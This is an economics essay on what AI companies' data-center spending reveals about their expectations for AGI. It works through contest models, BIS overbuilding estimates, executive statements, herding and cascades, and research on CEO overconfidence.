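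*Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models companies that stop investing until they learn whether a tax will change. They then carry out the projects they had shelved, and investment temporarily surges. AI companies could similarly pause while waiting for a decision on data center permits or the results of a new model.

A company may also stop ordering because enough capacity is already on the way. In the model of Bar-Ilan and colleagues, a utility's next order depends on its total capacity, including plants still under construction. Sometimes the slowdown isn't the company's choice, as when Microsoft's suppliers delivered capacity late.

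What the company does with its unfinished sites is better evidence. If it delays chip orders but keeps paying for land and grid connections, it still thinks it may want to build. If it sells the sites, it has probably lowered its forecast or run short of cash.

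## Races in which few firms win

A company loses little by postponing a data center if the same opportunity will be there next year, but in a race that only one or two companies can win, the opportunity may be gone by then. The prize may also be so large that a company will spend heavily for a small chance of winning it.

### A small chance of a very large prize

Suppose a company can spend $200 billion for a chance at a $5 trillion prize, and it doesn't get the money back even if it wins. The spending breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 200/5,000, or 4%. A manager who puts the chance at 5% should go ahead, provided the company could survive the loss, even though she thinks the money will probably be wasted.

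That 4% is the chance that the prize materializes multiplied by the chance that this company then wins it. If she considers her company one of five equal contenders, she needs to think the prize has at least a 20% chance of materializing.

Her chance of winning also depends on what rivals spend. Economists study such situations with contest models, in which companies spend to raise their chance of a prize and the losers don't get their money back. In the best-known version, from the economist Gordon Tullock, each company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If company i spends x_i and all the companies together spend X, its expected profit is

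$$\frac{x_i}{X}V - x_i$$

Here V is the expected prize, meaning the size of the prize multiplied by the chance that it materializes. The company keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar of expected winnings:

$$V\,\frac{X-x_i}{X^2} = 1$$

If there are n identical companies, each spends the same amount x, so X = nx. Substituting this and solving for x gives

$$x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

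If five companies compete for an expected prize of $5 trillion, each spends 4/25 of it, or $0.8 trillion, for a total of $4 trillion.

| Companies | Each spends | Together they spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $5 trillion |
| 2 | $1.25 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| 5 | $0.8 trillion | $4 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 10 | $0.45 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $0.05 trillion |

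In Tullock's model, a company with no rivals spends almost nothing because any amount wins. This is unrealistic for AI because even a monopolist would have to pay to develop the technology, while in the model the prize already exists and spending only determines who gets it. But the example shows that a company's spending may reveal little about its beliefs. All the companies in the table expect the same prize, and their budgets range from nearly zero to $1.25 trillion.

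### Which beliefs fit the spending

In the model, spending depends only on the size of the prize multiplied by its probability. Each of the five companies spends $0.8 trillion whether the prize is a certain $5 trillion, a 10% chance of $50 trillion or a 1% chance of $500 trillion.

The same formula can estimate the expected prize from real budgets. The five largest spenders' capex from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, comes to about $2.45 trillion. If five equal companies spent all of that on a contest, it would be four fifths of the expected prize, so the expected prize would be about $3.1 trillion. A 6% chance of a $50 trillion prize has roughly that expected value. The true expected prize is probably smaller, because ordinary customers will pay for much of the capacity.

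The prize may be unrelated to AGI. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as defending a cloud business that it put at $250 billion. A cloud company that thinks customers will leave if it can't offer good AI has a reason to invest in AI even if its managers consider AGI a fantasy.

The date of the prize matters somewhat. At a 10% discount rate, $5 trillion today is equivalent to $6.7 trillion in three years or about $34 trillion in twenty, so a large enough distant prize could in principle justify the same spending. But servers bought in 2026 can't help win a prize awarded in 2046 unless the early lead lasts in some other form, such as loyal customers or experienced staff. If we knew that a company was buying servers specifically to win a race to AGI, that would be evidence against a very long timeline, but we usually know only that the company is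 racing, not that the race is to AGI.

### How rivals change a company's budget

A company's budget also depends on what its rivals believe. If one company's expected prize is $5 trillion and its rival's is $0.5 trillion, then in Tullock's model the first spends about $413 billion and the second about $41 billion. If the rival's expected prize were also $5 trillion, each would spend $1.25 trillion. The first company therefore roughly triples its budget when its rival becomes as optimistic as it is, although its own view of AI hasn't changed.

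In this two-company case, the ratio of the budgets equals the ratio of the expected prizes. Comparing companies' budgets may therefore reveal more than adding them up, at least if the companies have similar costs and access to money. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the company that spends more thinks the prize is more likely or thinks it is larger.

Sequoia Capital argues that whenever Microsoft escalates, Amazon has a reason to escalate too, and vice versa. The standard contest supports this only up to a point. If rivals together spend S, the condition for the last dollar implies that a company's best budget is

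$$x = \sqrt{VS} - S$$

| Rivals' combined spending | Company's best budget, if V is $5 trillion |
|---|---|
| $0.2 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| $3.2 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| $4 trillion | $0.47 trillion |
| $5 trillion | Nothing |

The company should respond to its rivals' spending increases by spending more only while their combined spending is below a quarter of the expected prize. Above that level, each extra dollar adds too little to its chance of winning, and it should cut back. With five equal companies, each one's rivals already spend well over that amount. So if all five keep matching one another's increases, the contest alone doesn't explain it. They may have raised their estimates of the prize or be imitating one another.

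Companies also have to guess how advanced their rivals are. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper on what competitors know about each other, cites research in which a company that overestimates a rival's capability can overinvest. It also cites research finding that a company may give up if it learns it is far behind. A jump in spending could therefore result from a rumor about another lab.

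### The BIS estimate of overbuilding

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, models the AI boom as a contest in which companies compete over time for a few dominant positions. According to The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*, investment across the industry drives progress, but only a handful of winners collect the rewards. In Tullock's contest, by contrast, the prize is fixed and nearly all the spending is wasted from society's point of view. In the BIS model some spending is useful, and the question is how far competition pushes companies past the efficient amount.

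The paper calibrates the model using company accounts and disclosed deals. Under what it calls a conservative baseline, the companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The figure rises to about three times when demand is less elastic, meaning customers buy little more computing when its price falls. In that case, extra capacity presumably shifts revenue between companies more than it serves new uses.

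These ratios would considerably change the beliefs we infer from spending. The break-even calculation that gave a 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity treated all the spending as a response to productivity. If companies spend 1.5 times as much as productivity alone would justify, the same formula gives about a 1.9-fold jump, and if they spend three times as much, it gives about a 1.2-fold jump. This adjustment is rough because the two models define their baselines differently, but it suggests that rivalry could account for a lot of what looks like optimism.

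The rest of the BIS paper is about how the boom might end. Companies rush to commit early because they want a head start, and they fund this with debt and circular deals, in which a supplier funds a customer who then buys from it. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, a BIS economist, writes that the more capacity the sector builds, "the higher the productivity bar it must clear". If revenue disappoints, indebted companies have to sell specialized AI hardware at fire-sale prices, so their losses grow with their debt. Early commitment makes a bust more likely, and a larger boom makes the bust deeper.

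The paper also maps the financial links between companies and finds that one company's failure could spread to others through chains of exposures, especially if the network is concentrated. A company that made cautious forecasts could still suffer because a customer or borrower made bold ones.

Companies can overbuild without any of them making a mistake, because each spends what is best for itself given what the others spend. This is the important result for timelines, but the paper assumes a winner-take-most market, so its estimate can't be used as evidence that AI is one. Fortune (2026) describes similar BIS modeling in which the sector's total payoff net of investment shrinks as competition intensifies and could become negative in adverse scenarios. In the five-company example, the companies would together lose $1 trillion if they spent $4 trillion and the prize turned out to be worth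 $3 trillion.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competing companies can together spend more on industrial research than is best for society, while each makes less progress than would be ideal, because they duplicate one another's work. Data centers are less wasteful in this respect, since customers can use all of them. The BIS paper adds that competition encourages borrowing as well as spending. Stanford Economic Review's *The economics behind the AI boom* (2026) points out that a company ignores the profits it takes from its rivals. If a new model earns its maker $10 billion a year but takes $8 billion of that from a competitor, the industry gains only $2 billion, yet the maker will invest as though the whole $10 billion were new.

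### The risk of building too little

Executives have defended their spending with an argument that fits the contest model well. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the industry was heading for too much capacity. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If the company did build too much, he said, the infrastructure would be useful across its businesses and would last a long time, so Alphabet could work through the excess. (This is truer of buildings than of servers, which were the largest part of its capex that quarter.)

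Pichai didn't mention AGI in his answer. When the same analyst asked whether AI models were about to hit a wall, Pichai said enough optimization was under way to keep improving them either way.

His argument is about the relative cost of building too little and building too much. If each dollar of missing capacity costs a company $4 in lost business and each dollar of idle capacity costs it $1, the company should keep building until the chance that it has enough capacity reaches 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. It will then build more than it expects to need. An outsider who treated that capacity as the company's demand forecast would overestimate the forecast and infer a timeline that is too short.

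Mark Zuckerberg made the argument in terms of timelines in September 2025. He told the journalist Alex Heath that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). If superintelligence became possible in three years and Meta had built for it to arrive in five, he said, the company would be out of position for what he considered the most important technology in history.

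Suppose building early would waste $200 billion if the five-year date is right. If we count the loss Meta would avoid by not being late as its gain, the threshold formula for a large bet gives the lowest probability of the three-year date that would justify building early.

| What Meta loses by being late | Minimum chance of the three-year date |
|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% |
| $800 billion | 20% |
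| $1.8 trillion | 10% |
| $4.8 trillion | 4% |

Zuckerberg's argument therefore works even for someone who is almost sure that superintelligence won't arrive within three years, as long as being late would do Meta enough harm. But it requires some chance of an early arrival. Someone who was sure that superintelligence would take 20 to 25 years would have no reason to hurry, because Meta could build the servers later.

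The following month, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he was more explicit about the range, saying that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. He did not say which he believed, but he thought Meta should build early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". The budget therefore reflected the early end of the range more than its middle.

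He also explained what Meta would do if superintelligence took longer. It could use the extra computing power in its core business, which he said could profitably use much more than it had. In the worst case, it would slow construction until it needed the capacity it had already built. If he was right about the core business, overbuilding would cost Meta little, and even a tiny chance of early superintelligence would justify it. This explanation makes Meta's spending weaker evidence about when he expects superintelligence. Shareholders were not very reassured, and Meta's shares plunged, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

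Overspending can also be the worse mistake. Dario Amodei refused to place a trillion-dollar order because buying too much could bankrupt Anthropic. Dubach remarks in *AI Capex Arms Race* that companies spending three times as much as Anthropic apparently believe they have found a hedge that Amodei could not. They probably have, but for Alphabet and Meta the hedge is a large advertising business that can absorb a loss and use spare computing power, rather than a better forecast.

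### Does the winner take all?

How much companies should spend on a race depends on how many of them can win. The next table keeps the total expected prize at $5 trillion but divides it equally among one or more winners. The model draws the winners one at a time, and each remaining company's chance of being drawn equals its share of the remaining companies' total spending. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 paper by Derek Clark and Christian Riis that analyzes this kind of contest.

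| Winners among five companies | Each company spends | Together they spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 billion | $4.0 trillion |
| 2 | $675 billion | $3.4 trillion |
| 3 | $522 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| 4 | $321 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 5 | Nothing | Nothing |

With two winners instead of one, spending falls by only about 16%. If every firm wins an equal share regardless of what it spends, firms have no reason to compete.

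So far, the market for AI models doesn't look like one with a single winner. In 2024, on the call where he warned about underinvesting, Pichai said that models were converging on similar basic capabilities. OpenAI's early lead didn't prevent Anthropic from reaching annualized revenue of about $81 billion by the end of October 2026. *The great AI game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, finds that open-source models have consistently closed the gap to the frontier within months, though it considers the US-China contest a real race for first place.

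*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that models are becoming a commodity and that companies will compete mainly over applications, where customers find it hard to switch. The argument depends partly on capabilities leveling off, and it would be weaker if the best models kept improving quickly and customers would pay for the difference.

Cheap imitation reduces the prize, since the winner has less time to charge high prices, and in Tullock's model a smaller prize means less spending. But according to Stanford Economic Review, cheap imitation could also push companies to race harder to avoid falling out of the leading group. Which effect is larger depends on whether a company that falls behind can catch up later.

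The case for only a few winners relies mostly on scale. Mint's *AI boom*, an opinion piece, predicts that no more than two or three companies will succeed, because large providers have lower costs and network effects attract customers to those that are already large. The scale argument would still apply to data centers if models became interchangeable. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that as models become more alike, the advantage will go to whoever can finance, build and run the infrastructure most cheaply. Companies would then have a strong reason to outspend one another on data centers, even without AGI.

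Self-improvement is the argument for a single winner that depends most on AGI. An AI system that could do AI research would help its owner build a better system, which could do more research. Suppose one lab is six months behind another and capability, on some scale, doubles every year. The leader is then ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to two months, the same lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of eight. Imitators could still limit the lead by copying published methods or learning from the leader's products, so the leader might keep its best systems private. Nobody knows whether progress would speed up that much, since chip shortages or slow experiments could hold it back.

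A company that expects such a takeoff soon has a strong reason to spend heavily now, but companies can have nearly the same incentive in an ordinary market where many survive. In Tullock's formula, x_i/X can represent a company's share of the market instead of its chance of winning the whole market, and the expected profit is unchanged. Five companies that divide $5 trillion of future profit in proportion to their spending would each spend $0.8 trillion, the same as in a race with one winner.

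## What it means when several firms invest together

Companies in a race have strategic reasons to match one another's spending. Their decisions may also be connected for non-strategic reasons, which affects how much an observer can learn from them. Five doctors who each examine a patient and reach the same diagnosis are more convincing than one doctor whose diagnosis four colleagues repeat. Similarly, the five largest AI spenders could have reached their conclusions independently, or they could be repeating one company's judgment.

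### Independent decisions and copies

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is close, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a company is twice as likely to invest heavily if AGI is close as if it is far off, because its managers know things that outsiders don't. If one company invests heavily, her odds double to 2 to 4, or 33%. If five companies independently decide to do so, her odds double five times, to 32 to 4, or 89%. But if four of the five merely copied the first, she should stay at 33%, because those four would have invested regardless of what they knew.

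An observer usually can't tell which companies copied. Suppose a company using its own judgment invests 80% of the time if AGI is close and 40% of the time if it isn't, and each later company has a 50% chance of copying an earlier one that invested. A later company then invests 90% of the time if AGI is close and 70% of the time if it isn't, so its investment has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

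| Chance that each later company copies | Likelihood ratio of each later decision | Observer's probability after all five invest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 89% |
| 25% | 1.55 | 74% |
| 50% | 1.29 | 58% |
| 75% | 1.12 | 44% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 33% |

### Why a sensible company might copy

Copying can be rational. In an information cascade, someone who has seen what others chose does best to choose the same, whatever their own information suggests. Banerjee (*A simple model of herd behavior*, 1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, 1992) developed the idea independently.

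In a data-center version of the basic model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, companies A, B, C and so on decide in turn whether to build. Building costs $50 billion and returns $100 billion if AGI is close and nothing if it isn't. Each company initially puts the odds that AGI is close at 50%. It also has private evidence, such as test results from an unreleased model, that correctly indicates whether AGI is close two times out of three. It can see whether earlier companies built, but not their evidence.

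Company A builds if its evidence is favorable. Company B then builds if its own evidence is favorable too. If B's evidence is unfavorable, it cancels out A's, and B tosses a coin.

Suppose companies A and B both build, and company C has unfavorable evidence. A's decision doubles C's odds, and C's own evidence halves them again. B's decision multiplies them by 1.25 (less than 2, because B may have tossed a coin). That leaves C's odds at 1.25 to 1, or 56%, so C builds despite its evidence. Company D knows that C would have built whatever its evidence, so D learns nothing from C's decision and makes the same calculation, as does every company after it.

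An observer who starts at 20% and sees five companies build in this way should multiply her odds by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, which raises her estimate to 38%, rather than the 89% she would reach by doubling her odds for each company. Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula implies that an industry with evidence of this quality eventually settles on the wrong choice two times in seven, however many companies join. If the companies could see one another's evidence, the chance of error would shrink toward zero as their number grew.

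Cascades are also fragile. Even if fifty companies have built, the fiftieth knows hardly more than the third did. If bad news only as informative as one company's private evidence then became public, the next company with unfavorable evidence would put the chance at 38% and stay out. Minor news could therefore cause a sudden fall in AI spending. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in a paper on herding and business cycles, observe that new technologies have often brought massive investment that ended in a severe downturn.

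The model doesn't fit AI companies very well, because each company in it makes a single yes-or-no decision, while real companies revise their budgets every quarter and can choose any amount. A doubtful company could build less than its rivals, who might then notice its doubts. *Financial Crises as Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2003) tries to rebut the criticism that herds disappear when investment can be any amount. For AI, the criticism seems at least partly right. But a company's budget also depends on its cash, suppliers and attitude to risk, so rivals would have trouble working out how far doubt explained a small budget.

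In a cascade, the companies that copy others still believe that building will probably be profitable. Company C's spending is therefore good evidence of what its managers believe, but their beliefs add nothing to what A and B already knew.

### Managers who would rather be wrong together

Managers who worry about their reputations may also ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments, as Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Copying is rational for the manager but inefficient for society. In their model, able managers tend to get similar information, so a manager who disagrees with the rest looks less able. A mistake also does less harm to a manager's reputation if the others made it too. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that managers in the model would generally herd even if able managers' information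 were no more alike than other managers'.

The table gives invented scores for what happens to a manager's reputation when her rivals have all built.

| Her choice | AI pays off | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Builds like her rivals | 0 | −2 |
| Holds back alone | −10 | +1 |

When her rivals are all building, a manager protects her reputation by building too if she puts the chance that AI pays off above 3/13, or 23%. If her rivals had all held back, and being wrong alone still cost 10, being wrong along with her rivals cost 2 and being right alone earned 1, she would build only if she put the chance above 77%. A manager whose estimate is between 23% and 77% does whatever her rivals do, so her decision reveals very little about her forecast.

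This explanation fits hired executives better than Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta's shareholder votes and doesn't need to impress a future employer.

### Do companies follow their peers?

Companies in the same industry tend to increase and cut investment together. They may be copying one another, or they may all be responding to the same changes in demand. *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2021) presents a way to distinguish these explanations.

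Companies in the same city tend to invest at similar times, even in unrelated businesses, probably because local people share information. So if Boston's footwear and optical companies start investing more, a Boston furniture maker probably will too, for reasons that a rival furniture maker in Austin can't see. If the Austin company then invests more, it is probably responding to its rival's investment. The economists excluded local companies that supplied or bought from the Austin company's industry, since these might be connected to it in other ways.

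The 2017 working-paper version applied this method to 6,592 American companies from 1996 to 2011. When investment by a company's peers rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference), the company raised its own by 3.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the average rate. That estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly 0.7 to 6.7 points. A simple comparison, which does not separate copying from shared shocks, gave 4.6 points.

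Two checks suggest that this wasn't just a shared shock. First, the economists replaced each Boston furniture maker with a random Boston company in an unrelated business and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. If news from Boston had been reaching Austin directly, the effect should have remained, but it averaged almost exactly zero. Second, a shared shock should affect companies with similar products most, but the effect was stronger among companies whose products were less alike.

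Bustamante and Frésard conclude that managers treat a rival's investment as information about demand, roughly as in a cascade, but still use their own information. They found no sign that companies followed their peers more closely when the chief executive's pay depended on outperforming those peers, which they take as evidence against reputational herding. But that test might miss a manager who follows peers because she is worried about her next job.

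Other studies mostly support this. *Local peer effects and corporate investment* (Bao and Götz) used increases in state corporate taxes to identify investment changes unrelated to business prospects, and found that companies followed their neighbors. *Learning from Peers' Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Foucault and Frésard, 2014) found that a one standard deviation rise in peers' valuations was associated with 5.9% more investment. But *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices* (Ozoguz, Rebello and Wardlaw, 2018) found that companies invested less when the share prices of industry leaders or especially threatening rivals rose, so a strong rival can apparently discourage investment too.

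It is hard to say how far these results apply to AI. In the 2017 paper, the effect appeared only in concentrated industries and only among companies smaller than their peers, for which it was about 10 points. AI computing is concentrated, so this would make Oracle and the neoclouds more likely to follow than Amazon. But the average company in the sample had 56 peers, and no company in it was spending on anything like this scale.

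### What the AI companies did

In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft and Oracle increased their capex, Alphabet's barely changed, and Amazon and Meta cut theirs. By 2025 all five were increasing it by roughly half or more. This could be a cascade, with Microsoft, OpenAI's early backer, as company A, but the five companies could equally have noticed at about the same time that customers wanted AI.

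The dates of the firms' announcements don't show whether they are reacting to each other. The four largest spenders usually report results within days of one another, so their guidance changes together even if they made their decisions months apart. It would be stronger evidence if a company regularly revised its guidance a quarter after a surprise in a rival's, with no change in its own orders. With so few companies and quarters, even that pattern could be a coincidence.

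Shared suppliers can make companies' budgets move together even when the companies aren't copying each other. If chip prices rise, all five companies spend more in the same quarter. Shared customers matter more for timelines. Amazon is building 5 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic, which has also committed $111.1 billion to Google. Anthropic's forecast of its own revenue therefore affects both Amazon's and Google's budgets, and an observer who treats those budgets as independent evidence counts the forecast twice.

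Shared advisers make the companies' opinions less independent, but they may also reduce copying. If the same analysts talk to every company, each already knows much of what its rivals know, so it has less to learn from their budgets. Bustamante and Frésard found a weaker peer effect among companies with more analysts in common, although the difference was too small to be reliable.

Executives talk about the fear of missing out. Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg both described a form of it when they said that building too little was the greater risk. But a survey in which most executives admitted to this fear would be hard to interpret, because they might be afraid of losing customers, of missing something a rival knows, or of being the only ones to get it wrong. A survey would be more useful if it asked how much they would spend if they couldn't see their rivals' budgets.

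### Companies that held back

The five companies are on the list because they spend the most, so it isn't surprising that they all spend a lot. To judge how much their agreement means, an observer also has to count the companies that could have joined them and didn't. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than six of the 510 companies in its sample have very large technology capex. Most of the others would never build data centers, even if they were sure that AGI was close, so their absence means little.

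Apple's absence is more interesting, because Apple could afford to build. Yu and colleagues used a language model to score companies' AI adoption from their annual reports. Since 2023, Apple has been the only one of the "Magnificent Seven" technology giants without the top score. (The scores measure how far a company uses AI in its business, not what it spends on data centers.)

Apple's restraint should affect the observer's estimate less if Apple was unlikely to build in the first place. Suppose it had the same chances of building as the others, 80% if AGI is close and 40% if it isn't. It would then hold back 20% of the time if AGI is close and 60% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of one third, and her estimate would fall from 89% to 73%. But Apple mainly sells devices and can rent computing or license other companies' models. If its chance of building was 10% with AGI close and 5% otherwise,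 her estimate should fall only to 88%. Either way, Apple's example shows that a very rich technology company can decline to follow the others.

### Signs of independent judgment

If the companies were judging for themselves, they would sometimes disagree. With the same 80% and 40% chances, five independent companies would all invest about 33% of the time if AGI were close and 1% of the time if it weren't. An observer who starts with a 20% credence that AGI is close should therefore expect all five to invest about 7% of the time. If four of the companies always copied the fifth, she should expect it 48% of the time. Complete agreement should make her suspect copying, unless she picked the companies because they invested.

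It would be good evidence of independence if a company cut its orders after disappointing results from its own models while its rivals were still expanding, or raised them while its rivals were cutting. Planning documents written before the rivals announced their budgets would also help. Oracle's planned cut in fiscal 2029 departs from the pattern, but its lenders may be the reason.

Microsoft's reduced forecast in October 2026 offers a small test of whether rivals are learning sensibly from Microsoft or copying it blindly. Late suppliers caused the cut, so it isn't evidence about demand, and a rival that trimmed its next forecast simply because Microsoft had done so would be copying.

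### When the companies share good information

Companies can also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. AI developers can see that larger training runs have kept producing better models, and cloud companies can see orders arriving faster than they can fill them. A company would be foolish to ignore such evidence just to be independent.

Shared evidence can be strong, but it doesn't get stronger when more companies act on it. Suppose all five invest because of one scaling result that is eight times as likely if AGI is close as if it isn't. The observer's 20% should rise to 67%, whether one company acts on the result or fifty do. If she has already taken the result into account, the companies' spending should not change her estimate. She learns something new only from their private evidence, such as the performance of unreleased models.

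The same caution applies when people combine corporate spending with other forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing trends are independent methods, so the signal is stronger when all of them move toward earlier dates, as they have. But they note that prediction markets often shift after a major model release. The researchers who answer surveys and the executives who set budgets see those releases too, so some of the agreement between the methods probably comes from reactions to the same few events.

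Customer orders are probably the best evidence the companies share. They may fully justify the construction, but they are evidence about demand for computing, not about AGI.

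## Executive overconfidence and conflicts with shareholders

Executives can judge the same orders and test results differently, and they may also have personal reasons to build. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI within five years. An overconfident chief executive puts the chance at 60% and approves a huge data center budget. The budget reflects what he believes, but his belief is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. His rival accepts the 20% estimate but approves an equally large budget because running a bigger company will bring her more pay and prestige, so her spending doesn't show that she expects AGI soon.

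### How overconfidence raises a budget

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, model an executive who invests until one more dollar seems to return only a dollar. If R(I) is the expected return from investing I, and he overestimates returns by a proportion Δ, he stops when

$$(1+\Delta)\,R'(I) = 1$$

Here R′(I) is the true expected return on the last dollar. Ignoring interest, suppose that investing I billion dollars returns 20√I billion. An executive who forecasts accurately invests $100 billion and gets back $200 billion. One who overestimates returns by 20% invests $144 billion, expects $288 billion and gets $240 billion. The second executive's budget is 44% too large, but the company's profit is only $4 billion lower, so shareholders may not notice the mistake.

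An overconfident executive may invest less if he has to sell new shares to fund the investment, because he thinks investors undervalue the company. Suppose they value it at $1 trillion and he thinks it is worth $1.2 trillion. To raise $100 billion, he must give the new shareholders an eleventh of the enlarged company, which he thinks is worth about $118 billion. He would rather spend the company's own cash or borrow cheaply. The model therefore predicts that overconfident executives' budgets will follow their companies' cash more closely than other executives' do.

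### Executives who hold their options too long

To test this, Malmendier and Tate used executives' personal finances to identify the overconfident ones. Companies pay chief executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. Because a chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on the company, a cautious one would use the options once they were worth a lot, sell the shares and put the money elsewhere. One who keeps the options is betting that the share price will go on rising.

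The sample covered 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Under one measure, chief executives counted as overconfident if they repeatedly kept options into the fifth year when the share price was at least 67% above the exercise price. Under another, they counted as overconfident if they had ever kept an option until its final year, as 85 of 661 had.

The executives who kept options beyond the 67% threshold did no better, on average, than if they had sold in the fifth year and bought the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They beat the index only 46% of the time. This suggests that they were not acting on better information than investors had.

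An extra dollar of cash flow went with about 23 cents more investment under the chief executives who repeatedly exercised their options late than under others. When chief executives were instead grouped by whether they had ever kept an option to its final year, the difference was about 50 cents in the fifth of companies that most needed outside capital. It wasn't statistically reliable in the other four fifths.

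The effect looks much smaller in later data. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, repeated the analysis for 1997 to 2012 and found a difference of only 1 or 2 cents per dollar. It was about 2 to 5 cents among companies with weak credit ratings or none, and close to zero among companies with good ratings. (The two studies use different controls and data sources, so part of the decline may come from the method.)

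The later result does not rule out overconfidence among executives at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, even though these companies have had good credit ratings for years. The studies measure how closely investment follows cash flow, since nobody knows how much each company should have invested. An overconfident executive with plenty of cash would overinvest every year, whether cash flow rose or fell, so this measure would not reveal it.

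### Does late exercise show overconfidence?

Executives may keep their options even if they aren't especially optimistic. Heron and Lie, in *Do stock options overcome managerial risk aversion?*, found that executives are less likely to exercise early when the company's shares are more volatile. An option's owner gains from large rises in the share price but doesn't bear the full loss from large falls, so volatility can be a reason to keep it.

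Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek, in *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, followed 35 chief executives who had each worked at two companies. If holding vested options reflected a lasting trait, the measure should have classified each executive the same way at both companies, but 57% counted as overconfident at only one, and they tended to keep their options where growth prospects were better. This is a serious objection to the measure, though the data didn't show individual option grants for most of the period, so the researchers had to estimate the average value of each executive's options. Malmendier and Tate warn that researchers using such estimates can confuse overconfidence with movements in the share price.

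Personality tests offer some support for the measure. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) used a consulting firm's four-hour interviews with candidates for management jobs. Among the 67 candidates who later ran public companies, those who kept options to the final year had scored lower on analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism, which fits psychologists' findings about overconfident people. But only nine of the 67 had kept their options that long.

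Exercising stock options late is probably a rough sign of optimism in a large sample of executives, but weak evidence about any one of them. It would be unwise to use option records to judge whether the head of an AI company is overconfident.

### Forecasts that are too narrow

Asking executives for forecasts avoids having to interpret their finances. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 13,346 forecasts of the S&P 500's return over the next year, mostly from chief financial officers. Each forecast included a range that the executive thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. The actual return fell within that range only 36.3% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past returns spanned 42.2 points.

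Ben-David and colleagues found that executives whose market forecasts were too narrow also gave narrow forecasts for their own companies' projects, and that their companies seemed to invest and borrow more. The researchers couldn't show that the narrow forecasts caused the extra investment. Usually only 5 to 8% of the executives they contacted replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

A follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), found that the finance chiefs' forecasts were about right on average, but their ranges were still far too narrow. The executives widened their ranges after the market surprised them. Stock market forecasters get this kind of correction every year, but no AGI forecast has ever come true, so executives who forecast AGI may be even worse at judging their uncertainty.

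Suppose a chief executive says there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032. If her range is too narrow by the same factor as the finance chiefs' ranges, about 2.9, it should cover nearly twelve years instead of four. Her central guess might still be reasonable, but the wider range leaves much more room for a late arrival.

Narrow forecasts also make waiting look less valuable. In the earlier example of a $100 million data center that would be worth either $60 million or $180 million, the right to wait a year was worth about $36 million. An executive who expected either $110 million or $130 million would have the same average forecast but value that right at only $18 million. She might therefore build sooner than a rival who had the same average forecast but recognized the wider range of outcomes.

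An outsider should learn less from an executive's sincere belief that AGI is coming soon if some executives would believe it regardless of the evidence. Suppose executives with good judgment expect AGI soon 80% of the time when it is close and 20% of the time when it isn't. An observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is close should raise that to 50% after learning that one of these executives expects it soon. But if half of all executives would expect AGI soon whatever the evidence, the 80% and 20% become 90% and 60%, and the observer should move only to 27%.

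Optimists may be common among people who run large companies. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and so tend either to reach the top or to be fired. Companies may also choose overconfident managers deliberately. Malmendier and Tate review research that links overconfidence to more successful innovation, especially in competitive industries, so a board might reasonably want an overconfident chief executive without trusting their forecasts.

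### Executives who gain from size

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that when companies have more cash than they can invest profitably, managers tend to spend the excess instead of returning it to shareholders. Managers gain power and often higher pay when their company grows, and economists call spending for this reason empire-building. Jensen thought debt could help, because interest payments leave managers with less money to waste.

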